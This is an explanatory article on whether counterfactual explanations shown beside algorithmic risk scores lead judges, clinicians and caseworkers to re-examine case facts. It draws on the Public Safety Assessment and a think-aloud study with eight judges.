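# Counterfactual explanations beside risk scores and their effect on human scrutiny

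## What a counterfactual explanation of a risk score shows

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the facts of a case that would have changed a computer tool's recommendation. If a bank's tool advises against a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant would have passed with a higher income. Judges, clinicians, loan officers and caseworkers often see a computed risk score when they make decisions, and a designer can print a counterfactual explanation next to it. One hope is that decision-makers who see which fact changed the recommendation will ask whether that fact is correct and whether it should count, but they may also ignore the explanation.

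### From features to a recommendation

A risk score is a number or category that represents the chance of a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, an unpaid loan or a missed court hearing. Scoring tools calculate it from features, which are inputs recorded about the case, such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier convictions. The simplest tools assign points to each feature from a printed table, and a clerk could add them up by hand.

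The Framingham Risk Score, which doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of cardiovascular disease over ten years, is based on a study that began in 1948 and followed thousands of people. Its developers estimated how strongly each feature was associated with later disease and converted the estimates into points, with separate tables for men and women. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (Bezerra, Viana and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a 70-year-old man with diabetes and untreated high blood pressure. He gets 14 points for age, 4 for total cholesterol, 3 for blood pressure, 3 for diabetes and 2 for having too little of the protective kind of cholesterol, for a total of 26. Another table converts this total into a risk above 30%, and any risk of 20% or more counts as high.

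That last step produces the recommendation, the label or action that a tool derives from the score, such as "high risk" or "release". The recommendation depends on a threshold that people choose. In US courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool for pretrial release decisions, local officials decide which scores lead to which release conditions, as Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) describe in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* A counterfactual explanation always describes a change that would move the score across such a threshold. A change that lowers the score without crossing the threshold leaves the recommendation the same.

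### The definition

Write x for the actual features of a case, f for the tool, and y′ for a recommendation other than the one the tool gave. Many different inputs would produce y′. The counterfactual is whichever of them lies closest to x, by some measure of distance d:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ for which f(x′) = y′

The explanation then states the difference between x and x′ in words, without having to describe the model's inner workings. In the founding paper on the method, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000, was refused a loan, and would have got it on £45,000. For models with no points table, such as neural networks, they find x′ by minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises missing the target output y′, and the second penalises distance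 from the real case x. They repeat the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

A good deal hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When they used plain squared distance, the search preferred to move the earlier grades, because grades run over a much shorter scale than exam scores. It ended with a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The distance they recommend instead adds up the change in every feature after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people in the data typically sit from the middle value:

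d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Under this distance, a change counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. The search now changed the exam score but not grades, and for the black students it also changed race. The formula needs an adjustment for yes/no features because their MAD is nearly always zero. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any switch in such a feature as a distance of one.

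Three terms recur in the literature on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is *sparse* if it changes few features, and *proximate* if the changed case stays near the real one. The two properties usually go together, but this depends on how distance is measured. Minimising squared distance tends to spread small changes over every feature, so the result is proximate but not sparse. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features untouched. A set of counterfactuals is *diverse* if its members differ from one another. Wachter and colleagues argued for offering several counterfactuals because the nearest change is not always the most useful one to know about. Mothilal and colleagues later built diversity into the search itself. For a pair of counterfactuals at distance D from each other, their measure is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if the two are identical and approaches one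 as they move apart. The search both rewards diversity and penalises distance from the real case, since a set chosen for diversity alone would soon include implausible people.

### An invented example

The following example uses an invented points tool that scores defendants awaiting trial and rates those with 4 or more points "high risk". The defendant is 22, with one prior conviction, one missed court date and no other charge pending.

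| Feature | Points in the tool | This defendant | Score after changing only this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 (aged 23 or over) |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 | 3 (no conviction) |
| Pending charge | 1 | 0 | 5 (a charge pending) |
| Missed court dates | 1 each, up to 2 | 1 | 3 (none missed) |

The total is 4, so the label is "high risk". Being slightly older, having no conviction, or having no missed date would each remove the label. If distance is just the number of features changed, these three changes are equally close, and a designer has to pick one or show them all.

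Another defendant is under 23 and has a prior conviction, a pending charge and two missed court dates, for the maximum of 6 points. No single change would lower the score enough. Removing either the age points or both missed dates leaves 4 points, and the conviction and pending charge are worth only one point each. A tool limited to one-feature counterfactuals would have none to show for this defendant, though the stakes are probably higher than in the borderline case.

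Moving the threshold also changes the explanation. If "high risk" had started at 3, the explanation would no longer list the 22-year-old's conviction or missed date, because removing either still leaves 3 points. It would list only age, so the judge's attention would go to age alone, even though the defendant and the points are the same. Counterfactuals can also show what would have raised a label. Under the original threshold, a 22-year-old with a conviction and no missed dates scores 3, and one missed date would have made the label "high risk".

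Bezerra and colleagues ran the Framingham tables on all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs. Among combinations with moderate or high risk, changing one feature was enough to reach a lower category in 47%, and changing two was enough in a further 35%. These percentages weight rare and common combinations equally, so the figures for actual patients could be quite different. The 70-year-old man is one of the harder cases because, with his age held fixed, he needs at least three changes to fall below the high-risk line in the men's table, for instance the best values for blood pressure and for both kinds of cholesterol.

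### How it differs from feature attribution

The main alternative is feature attribution, which gives every feature a number for how much it pushed the score up or down. For the invented tool, these numbers can be the points, which for the 22-year-old are 2 for age, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Attribution therefore ranks age first, whereas the counterfactuals rank all three features equally, because changing any one of them would have changed the result. For the defendant with 6 points, attribution is just as easy to give, but there are no single-feature counterfactuals.

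A feature can contribute a lot to a score without being decisive. In the Framingham case, the man's total cholesterol added more points than his blood pressure or his diabetes, but Bezerra and colleagues found that his age, blood pressure and diabetes together were enough to put him in the high-risk category whatever his cholesterol.

Both kinds of explanation get messier with complex models. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) explains a neural network that uses 55 features recorded over time to estimate whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within a day. The paper's attribution method scored each measurement against a baseline patient, the median of 100 patients from the training data. Its counterfactual method swapped in readings from other patients until the predicted risk fell out of the top 5%. It had to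 change three to five features each time, for example combining a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure. That example gives a clinician four things to recheck but doesn't indicate which to check first.

Mothilal and colleagues claim that counterfactuals have the advantage of showing the model's actual output for the changed input, while many attribution methods describe a simpler stand-in for the model. That is correct, but a counterfactual describes only one change and can leave out a great deal. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual changes someone's race, then race affected that person's result, but a feature that never appears in the explanation may still have mattered. A judge can therefore use the counterfactual to identify some facts worth checking, but not to conclude that the rest need no checking.

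### From the person scored to the person deciding

Counterfactual explanations were originally designed for decision subjects, the people whom a decision is about, rather than for judges or doctors. Wachter and colleagues wrote for these subjects when lawyers were disputing whether European data protection law gives them a right to an explanation. They named three aims: to help the subject understand the decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what to change to get a better result next time. The third aim guided much of the technical work. Mothilal and colleagues, for example, still open with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do, and they let users rule out impossible changes.

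Yacoby and colleagues, among others, later showed counterfactuals to decision-makers. This serves a different purpose, and some of the inherited design choices suit it badly. Methods built for applicants leave out age because an applicant can't act on being told that being older would have helped, and the Framingham study excludes both age and sex from its counterfactuals. A judge might have good reason to see the effect of age, and to ask whether being a few months older should decide where someone spends the time before trial. The missed court date may also be useful to the judge, who can find out what happened even though the defendant can't undo it.

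One passage in the founding paper does suit the decision-maker. Wachter and colleagues defend changing features one at a time, as if income were unrelated to occupation, partly because they want subjects to be able to make a "guided audit" of their data. Errors in a record do tend to be independent, since a typing mistake in one field leaves the others unchanged. A counterfactual can then be read as a list of entries where a mistake would have changed the outcome, and a caseworker can use that list just as well as an applicant can.

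### What a second look would be, and how to detect it

Re-examination means going back to a feature to check whether it is accurate, whether it should count in this case, or how much weight it deserves. A judge who reads that the 22-year-old would not be "high risk" without the missed court date might ask whether the record is right and why the defendant missed the date. The court may have sent the notice to an old address, the defendant may have been in hospital, or the entry may belong to somebody else with the same name. Yacoby and colleagues imagine a judge who learns that a label depends on an earlier felony conviction, asks what the charge was, and lowers the estimate of risk if the crime was non-violent. They also hope that judges will notice how easily a label changes and trust the tool less as a result, though a judge can do that without checking any facts about the defendant.

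Most studies don't measure whether people re-examine the facts of a case. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed more than 80 papers and tabulated what each measured: accuracy, time taken, understanding of the model, trust, reliance, perceived fairness and satisfaction. Their tables have no category for whether participants returned to the facts of the case. The nearest entries concern the model, such as spotting its errors or predicting its output. Reliance, meaning how far the final decision follows the recommendation, is the easiest of these outcomes to confuse with re-examination. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

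Whether people follow a tool, how accurate their decisions are, and how well they predict its score do not show whether they re-examined the case. A judge can investigate a missed court date, learn that the defendant simply stayed away, and then follow the recommendation. Another judge can override the tool out of general dislike for it without checking anything. Accuracy can rise because people copy a good tool, and a person can predict perfectly how the score responds to a missed date without asking about the defendant's actual missed date.

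In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a screen showing drug-dosing advice, some of it unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, but they looked back at the chart and the monitor no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The eye-tracking result is only suggestive, because the doctors had studied the chart minutes earlier and may have checked the advice against memory, and the eye-tracking worked for just 19 of them.

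Several direct measures of re-examination are available, each with its own blind spot.

- **Re-ranking.** Brown and colleagues asked nurses and physicians to rank the five features that most indicated danger, showed them an explanation, let them revise the list and counted the changes. This captures weight. It does not capture whether anyone doubted that a reading was accurate, and a participant can copy the explanation into the list without much thought.
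- **Requests for information.** Festor and colleagues recorded whether doctors wanted a senior opinion before and after seeing the advice. A request for the court file on a missed hearing would be closer to the mark, since it is aimed at one feature, but the experimenter has to have the file ready.
- **Reading time.** Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had online participants predict which students would drop out, with feature attributions as the explanation. In 44.8% of cases people spent under five seconds on it. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% missed it, though on that task the advice matched everyone's own first answer and they had little reason to read on. Time is a poor guide to quality as well: final answers that took over 20 seconds were right less often than those under two, perhaps because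 the slow cases were hard.
- **Gaze.** Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, counted how often doctors' eyes rested on each of four explanations. The counts did not correlate with how useful the doctors later rated them, which is a reason to distrust questionnaires here. For re-examination the gaze that matters is the one on the patient's record, after the explanation has appeared.
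- **Planted errors.** The experimenter puts a mistake in the record and sees who finds it. A model for this comes from prescribing software: in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and acted on some alerts that were clinically wrong.

Planted errors measure scrutiny most closely, because finding one requires checking the facts. In the invented tool, the summary could list a missed court date while the attached log shows that the defendant attended. If more judges catch the discrepancy when a counterfactual names the missed date, the explanation has prompted a check. A careful experimenter would also plant an error in a feature that the counterfactual leaves out, since judges who check one entry more closely may neglect the others.

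## Theoretical reasons to expect a second look, and to doubt it

Some people expect a printed counterfactual to prompt a second look, even though it contains no instruction to check anything. Their arguments rest on how people seek explanations, on what the counterfactual shows about which entries in a record matter, and on the chance that it will interrupt a hasty decision. Each argument has gaps, and some of those gaps suggest that the explanation could make scrutiny worse.

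### Explaining by contrast

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explainable AI* (2017) phrases their question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what they expected. A judge who expected a low score and sees "high risk" wants to know why the score is high rather than low. Miller's survey of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations and that complete explanations would be too mentally demanding.

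A counterfactual suits this habit because it states a difference between the real case and a nearby one with the other label. The philosopher Lipton argued that such answers are easier to give because they require only the difference between two cases, not every cause. Other philosophers are less convinced. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well. That dispute doesn't affect the psychological claim about what people ask for.

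An explanation that is easy to understand may still give no reason to check the facts. A judge who wanted to know the reason for a score and got a neat answer may well stop there. The contrast also has to match the judge's question. If the judge expected "high risk" all along, the counterfactual answers a question the judge didn't ask. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues for contrasting the tool's answer with the decision-maker's own reasoning, and says that researchers often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. The contrastive argument is therefore weakest when the judge and the tool agree, which is also when a wrong entry is easiest to overlook.

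### What a check is worth

The argument from sensitivity is stronger, and a small calculation makes it exact. Suppose, for illustration, that an entry in a defendant's record has a 5% chance of being wrong, that acting on the error would do 100 units of harm, and that checking the entry takes effort equivalent to 3 units. A check then prevents 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm on average, for a net gain of 2. This assumes that a check always uncovers an error and that the judge will follow the recommendation.

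The saving disappears if correcting the entry would leave the recommendation as it was. The judge would decide the same way with or without the check, and would have spent 3 for nothing. In general, a check pays if

p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, s is the chance that correcting it would change the recommendation, L is the cost of acting on the error, and c is the cost of the check. With the figures above, s has to be more than 0.6.

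A judge who doesn't know how the tool works has to guess s. Take a record with ten entries, exactly one of which could change the recommendation. If the judge can't tell which, s is 0.1 for each entry, and a check saves 0.5 on average for a cost of 3. Checking all ten would cost 30 to save 5, so the sensible course is to check nothing. A counterfactual that names the decisive entry raises s to 1 for that entry, and one check becomes worthwhile. (For a numerical feature the correction must also be large enough. An applicant whose income is £15,000 too low gains nothing when a clerk fixes a £200 typing error.)

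Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a reason to doubt that explanations add anything. They describe an explanation as a "garbling" of the features and the recommendation, meaning that it adds no information to them. A perfectly rational person who had both, and knew how they were related, would act the same with or without it. Real judges can't run a neural network in their heads, so a counterfactual can give them a result they couldn't work out themselves. It helps much less with a points table, because anyone who sees a total of 4 and a cutoff of 4, as in the invented tool, knows that losing any point would change the label. Counterfactuals should therefore make more difference with complex models than with the simple points tables that some courts use.

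The fixed cost of 100 is also questionable. A cutoff makes sense if it marks the risk at which two actions are equally bad. Suppose detaining a defendant costs 300 and a missed hearing after release costs 1,000, so detention costs less when the risk is above 30%. If the risk is 20% on the corrected record, release has an expected cost of 200, and wrongly detaining the defendant wastes 100, as before. If the risk is 28%, the mistake wastes only 20. A 5% chance of avoiding that is worth 1, which is less than the check costs. By this accounting, the least valuable corrections to find are those that only just cross the cutoff, and a search for the nearest counterfactual tends to find those. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about over-reliance, that following the tool is a lesser mistake when the person's own judgment was about as likely to be right. A defendant might reasonably object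 that being jailed over a wrong entry is just as bad at 28% as at 20%.

### Errors and facts that the counterfactual leaves out

Some errors matter only in combination, and a tool limited to single changes cannot reveal them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves a similar result in general terms, showing that concise explanations called "necessary reasons" may not exist for a given case, while "sufficient reasons" always exist but can be very numerous.

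Missing pairs of errors does little harm if errors are independent. Two entries that each have a 5% chance of error are both wrong in 0.25% of cases, so checking them has an expected benefit of 0.25 and takes an effort of at least 3. But if a clerk attaches another person's history to the file, several entries are wrong at once. Suppose the second entry is wrong in 80% of the cases where the first is wrong. If a judge checks the second only after finding an error in the first, the average effort is 3.15 and the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. The check is worthwhile, but no single-change counterfactual would prompt it.

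A counterfactual can't include facts that the tool doesn't record, which might be that the defendant has just found a steady job or now has a relative who will drive them to court. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, raise this problem for loan applicants, whose explanations may recommend changes that make no sense given the rest of their lives. For a judge, an unrecorded fact can be a good reason to depart from the recommendation even when every recorded entry is accurate. The calculation above misses this because s concerns the recommendation, whereas the judge is responsible for the decision.

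### Many counterfactuals for one case

The sensitivity argument also assumes a single counterfactual, although most cases have many. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant aged 25 who earns €25,000. The model would give the other result for someone aged 70 on the same income, or for someone aged 35 who earns €65,000. The first counterfactual changes fewer features, but the second is closer on a common scale. A loan officer would probably think about age after seeing the first and mainly about income after seeing the second.

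The common scale is a choice. Barocas and colleagues point out that in one lender's data an extra year in a job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Researchers have no agreed way to settle such choices. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking that they change the output, and notes that many of the other quality measures contradict one another.

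Brughmans and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets, with 200 cases from each, to measure how much the choice of method matters. In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow in local government would earn less than $50,000. Two methods changed only her capital gains. Another changed her sex, age and education, among other things, and another changed her to a married 17-year-old from Hong Kong. One method found no counterfactual. With random forests, a common type of model, at least one method left out any given feature 99.6% of the time on average, so whoever picks the method can keep almost any feature out of the explanation.

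Hinns and colleagues describe a fictional case in which a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Being male would also have been enough, but the lender doesn't mention it. A caseworker shown that explanation might carefully verify her income and never ask whether gender should count. The researchers found that auditors can hardly detect such selective explanations even with full access to the procedure, because explanations given in good faith also vary so much. A default setting steers attention just as well, even if no one means to mislead.

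Showing every counterfactual isn't a simple solution. Some methods produce tens or hundreds, none better than the others on every measure, and *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) criticises these methods for leaving users with too much choice. In the calculation, a long list brings back the original problem, because the judge again has more entries than are worth checking.

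### Interrupting quick acceptance

A counterfactual might also help by making people pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the tool. A *cognitive forcing function* is an intervention at the moment of decision that disrupts this quick thinking and prompts analytical reasoning. Examples from medicine include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring doctors to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. A counterfactual somewhat resembles the last of these because it brings up a different outcome.

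Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with explanations, but misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation along with the meal. Those in the forcing designs had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to an answer first.

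| When the AI was wrong | Picked the AI's ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better on them. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference to performance. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the design more.

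A counterfactual printed beside a risk score is more like the weakest condition in this experiment than the forcing designs, because it appears together with the recommendation and requires no response. A court could turn it into a forcing function, for instance by hiding the recommendation until the judge has confirmed the missed court date, but any extra scrutiny might then come from the delay and the required answer rather than from the counterfactual. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even forcing designs explain only the machine's decision, whereas good support would help people weigh several options.

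Forcing doesn't always work, either. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a forcing strategy seemed to improve doctors' reasoning when they thought aloud in interviews, but a randomised trial didn't confirm the benefit. The researchers suspected that participants had not engaged with the tool when nobody was watching. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A judge who sees a counterfactual on every case may soon stop paying attention to it.

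### The cost of reading and checking

Buçinca and colleagues attribute over-reliance mostly to mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide, not always consciously, whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with it. If using the explanation to check the tool's answer takes as much work as solving the problem alone, people will often accept the answer unchecked. Over-reliance should fall when the explanation saves a lot of effort, when it is easier to use, and when a correct answer pays more.

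They tested this with mazes, in which an AI named one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, although they had expected an effect in the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way unaided was hardest. In later experiments, over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to use and when correct answers earned more money.

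These results don't carry over easily to counterfactuals. Participants could spot a mistake by checking whether the highlighted path crossed a wall. The statement "without the missed court date, the label would not be high risk" is true of the tool even if the defendant never missed the date. A judge can read it in seconds but still has to find the court file to learn whether the entry is right. A counterfactual therefore helps the judge decide what to check but doesn't reduce the effort of checking it. If this account is right, judges would take a second look mainly when the file is easy to open or the stakes are high.

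Later work supports the account in part. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research at the Wharton School on people who let AI do their reasoning for them. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a secondhand source, money more than doubled the rate at which people overrode faulty AI answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. That fits the prediction about pay, but people still accepted most of the faulty answers. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, report a result that fits less well. Participants found shortest paths or corrected spelling and grammar with a full explanation, a partial one or none, and the partial explanations reduced over-reliance. A partial explanation presumably takes more effort to use, so it should have done worse on a simple reading of the cost-benefit account.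 Perhaps having to fill in the missing part drew people into the task. A counterfactual is also partial, but it looks like a finished sentence, so the reader may not notice that anything is missing.

### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four different predictions about a judge who sees a counterfactual.

The first is **closer scrutiny**. The judge asks for the file to check the named feature, and changes the decision only if the file contains a reason to.

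Judges may also **neglect** the explanation, either because they don't read it or because acting on it seems like too much work. They would then check and decide cases just as they do with the score alone, and few could say afterwards which feature the explanation named.

The judge might also make a **mistaken adjustment**, changing the decision without learning anything new about the defendant. A judge who has already allowed for a score near the cutoff might read that a small change would flip the label and discount the risk a second time. A judge might also mistake a statement about the model for one about the world. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes only the model, which may not reflect reality. The label would change without the missed court date, but this doesn't show that missing it made the defendant more likely to miss the next hearing.

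Finally, the explanation may lead the judge to **trust the tool more without checking it**. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people read explanations as a general sign of competence, regardless of their content. The judge would then follow the tool more often, including when it is wrong, and an explanation about a trivial feature might raise trust just as much.

An experiment could tell these apart by comparing judges who see the counterfactual with judges who see only the score:

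| Prediction | Checks of the named feature | Planted errors in that feature | Decisions when the record is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer scrutiny | More | Judges catch more | Change only after a check |
| Neglect | Same | Judges catch as many | Same |
| Mistaken adjustment | Same | Judges catch as many | Change without a check |
| Added trust | Same or fewer | Judges catch as many or fewer | Follow the tool more often |

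The last column matters because judges who follow fewer wrong recommendations may have found the errors or may just have lowered every borderline score. If the counterfactual leads half the judges to check more and the other half to trust more, the average may look as if they had all ignored it, so an experimenter needs several cases from each judge, some with the counterfactual and some without.

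## A think-aloud study with sitting judges

Only one published study appears to have shown counterfactual explanations of a risk score to sitting judges. Yacoby and colleagues asked eight US state judges to decide invented pretrial cases while talking through their reasoning. All eight at first mistook the hypothetical changes in the explanations for real ones. After the researchers corrected them, the judges ignored the explanations and kept their original decisions.

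### The Public Safety Assessment

All the judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It takes nine features and produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk that a released defendant will miss a hearing, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes/no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that trains courts to use the tool, lists the points:

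| Feature | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 (shared) | 1 | 1 (shared) |
| Felony conviction | 1 (shared) | 1 | 1 (shared) |
| Violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
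| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Older missed hearing | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

A defendant with both kinds of conviction gets the shared point only once. The totals then convert to scores. For missed hearings, the score is 4 for 3 or 4 points, 5 for 5 or 6 points, and 6 for the maximum of 7 points. For new arrests, the score is 3 for 3 or 4 points, 4 for 5 or 6 points, 5 for 7 or 8 points, and 6 for anything higher. Four points are enough for the violence flag.

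A local matrix turns the two scores into a recommendation. The study used a matrix similar to New Jersey's and lettered the recommendations from A to F. A is release without monitoring. B adds a monthly phone call, C adds a monthly meeting as well, and D means a call and a meeting every other week. E adds electronic monitoring or home detention to that, and F is no release. With those letters, New Jersey's matrix looks like this (dashes mark combinations that the points make impossible):

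| Missed-hearing score | New arrest: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | A | A | B | C | D | – |
| 3 | – | B | B | C | D | F |
| 4 | – | B | B | C | D | F |
| 5 | – | C | C | D | E | F |
| 6 | – | – | – | F | F | F |

Separate rules can override the matrix. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a murder charge leads to "no release" whatever the scores are, so no counterfactual based on the defendant's history would change the recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative behind the PSA, now discourages this kind of matrix. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to adopt one that doesn't mark high scores in orange or red, on the grounds that these colours can alarm judges needlessly, and that never recommends detention. Counterfactuals for the newer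 matrices would therefore only describe changes in the conditions of release.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) directs courts to include the defendant's result on all nine features in every report, so judges see more than the scores. But it can still be hard to tell from the report which features the recommendation depends on, because some count towards both scores.

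Take an invented 30-year-old with a non-violent charge, a misdemeanor conviction, a past jail sentence and two missed hearings in the past two years. He has 5 points for each outcome, which give a missed-hearing score of 5 and a new-arrest score of 4. Setting aside the rules for particular charges, New Jersey's matrix gives him a D. The effects of some single changes are:

| Change to the record | Missed-hearing score | New-arrest score | Recommendation |
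|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | D |
| One recent missed hearing instead of two | 4 | 3 | B |
| No past sentence to incarceration | 5 | 3 | C |
| A felony conviction as well | 5 | 4 | D |
| Aged 22 or under | 5 | 5 | E |
| Another charge pending | 5 | 5 | E |

One fewer missed hearing would move him down two levels because it lowers both scores, while an added felony conviction would make no difference. A judge would struggle to guess either effect from a list of his features. The explanation would also mix changes that lower the recommendation with changes that raise it, as many in the study did.

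### How the study worked

The researchers started from 500 anonymised cases in an Iowa county and gave the defendants invented names, races and dates of birth. They picked cases with varied charges and counterfactuals. To find each defendant's counterfactuals, they checked all combinations of the nine features and kept every one that was internally consistent, differed from the real record by a single edit, and changed the recommendation.

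The researchers recruited the judges directly and through referrals from other participants. Four judges came from a state in the Mountain region and four from one in the Southwest. They had served between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, with a mean of 16.4. Each joined a recorded video call of about an hour and worked through 4.4 cases on average, or about 35 in total.

Each session began with a short tutorial on counterfactual explanations and a few comprehension questions, such as what the tool would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. For each defendant, the judge read the charge, the features and the recommendation, thought aloud, and chose release conditions. The researchers showed the counterfactuals only after this choice, then asked whether the judge wanted to revise it.

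In the first round, the researchers didn't tell the four judges how they might use the explanations, to avoid influencing them. The results made the researchers wonder whether the judges had not understood the explanations, so they gave the next four a live presentation with concrete advice. For example, if a defendant is 22 and the recommendation would be different at 23, a judge who thinks a year of age shouldn't matter so much can adjust for it. These judges also had to explain counterfactuals in their own words, and nearly all did it well.

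### Hypothetical changes taken for facts

Even so, when counterfactuals came up in an actual case, the judges (P1 to P8 in the paper) almost always read them as updates to the defendant's record. P8 saw a counterfactual with one missed hearing instead of two and asked whether that was now the record to go by. P4 later said they had assumed that one of the features had changed. Judges revised their decisions because of this misreading, so the paper's finding that the explanations didn't alter decisions applies to the decisions they made once they understood the counterfactuals.

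Counterfactuals that added a pending charge caused particular trouble. P6 said that such a charge could certainly change the decision, and P8 wanted to know what the charge was. The tool adds the same points for any pending charge, but a judge would treat shoplifting and armed robbery very differently. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to prompt questions like P8's, but this one had no answer because the charge was hypothetical, a problem with all counterfactuals that add something to a record. If the explanation removes a missed hearing, the judge can look into the real one, but if it adds a pending charge, the judge can at most check whether the record has left one out.

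Explanations that listed changes in both directions caused the most confusion. One box on the screen listed changes that would make the recommendation less restrictive, and another listed changes that would make it more restrictive. Someone who mistakes these hypothetical changes for facts has to believe that the defendant has become both a lower and a higher risk. P1 declared an impasse. P2 asked about the defendant, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" P3 wondered whether all the changes applied at once.

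Yacoby and colleagues warn that this misreading could do serious harm. A judge who detained someone over a conviction that appears only in the explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process. The usual theoretical arguments about counterfactuals cover judges who draw the wrong conclusion from the tool's sensitivity, but not judges who mistake hypothetical facts for real ones.

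Whenever a judge seemed to be misreading an explanation, the researchers clarified that the changes were hypothetical and only illustrated how the tool worked. The judges then lost interest. P6 asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" P7 would still release the defendant, mainly because of the charge and the lack of missed hearings. P8 also kept the same decision and felt even more convinced that it was right. This suggests that an explanation can raise a judge's confidence without leading the judge to check anything, although it was only one remark, and P8 became more confident in the decision rather than in the tool.

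The extra training in the second round made no difference to any of this. Those judges could say what a counterfactual was during the presentation but still misread one about a particular defendant a few minutes later. Comprehension questions at the start of a study are therefore weak evidence that participants understand the explanations they see later.

### What one judge might use them for

P4 was the only judge to describe circumstances in which a counterfactual might matter. One was a very large jump, such as from a monthly phone call (B) to electronic monitoring or home detention (E). P4 would then wonder about the underlying maths and ask someone to explain why the tool was so sensitive.

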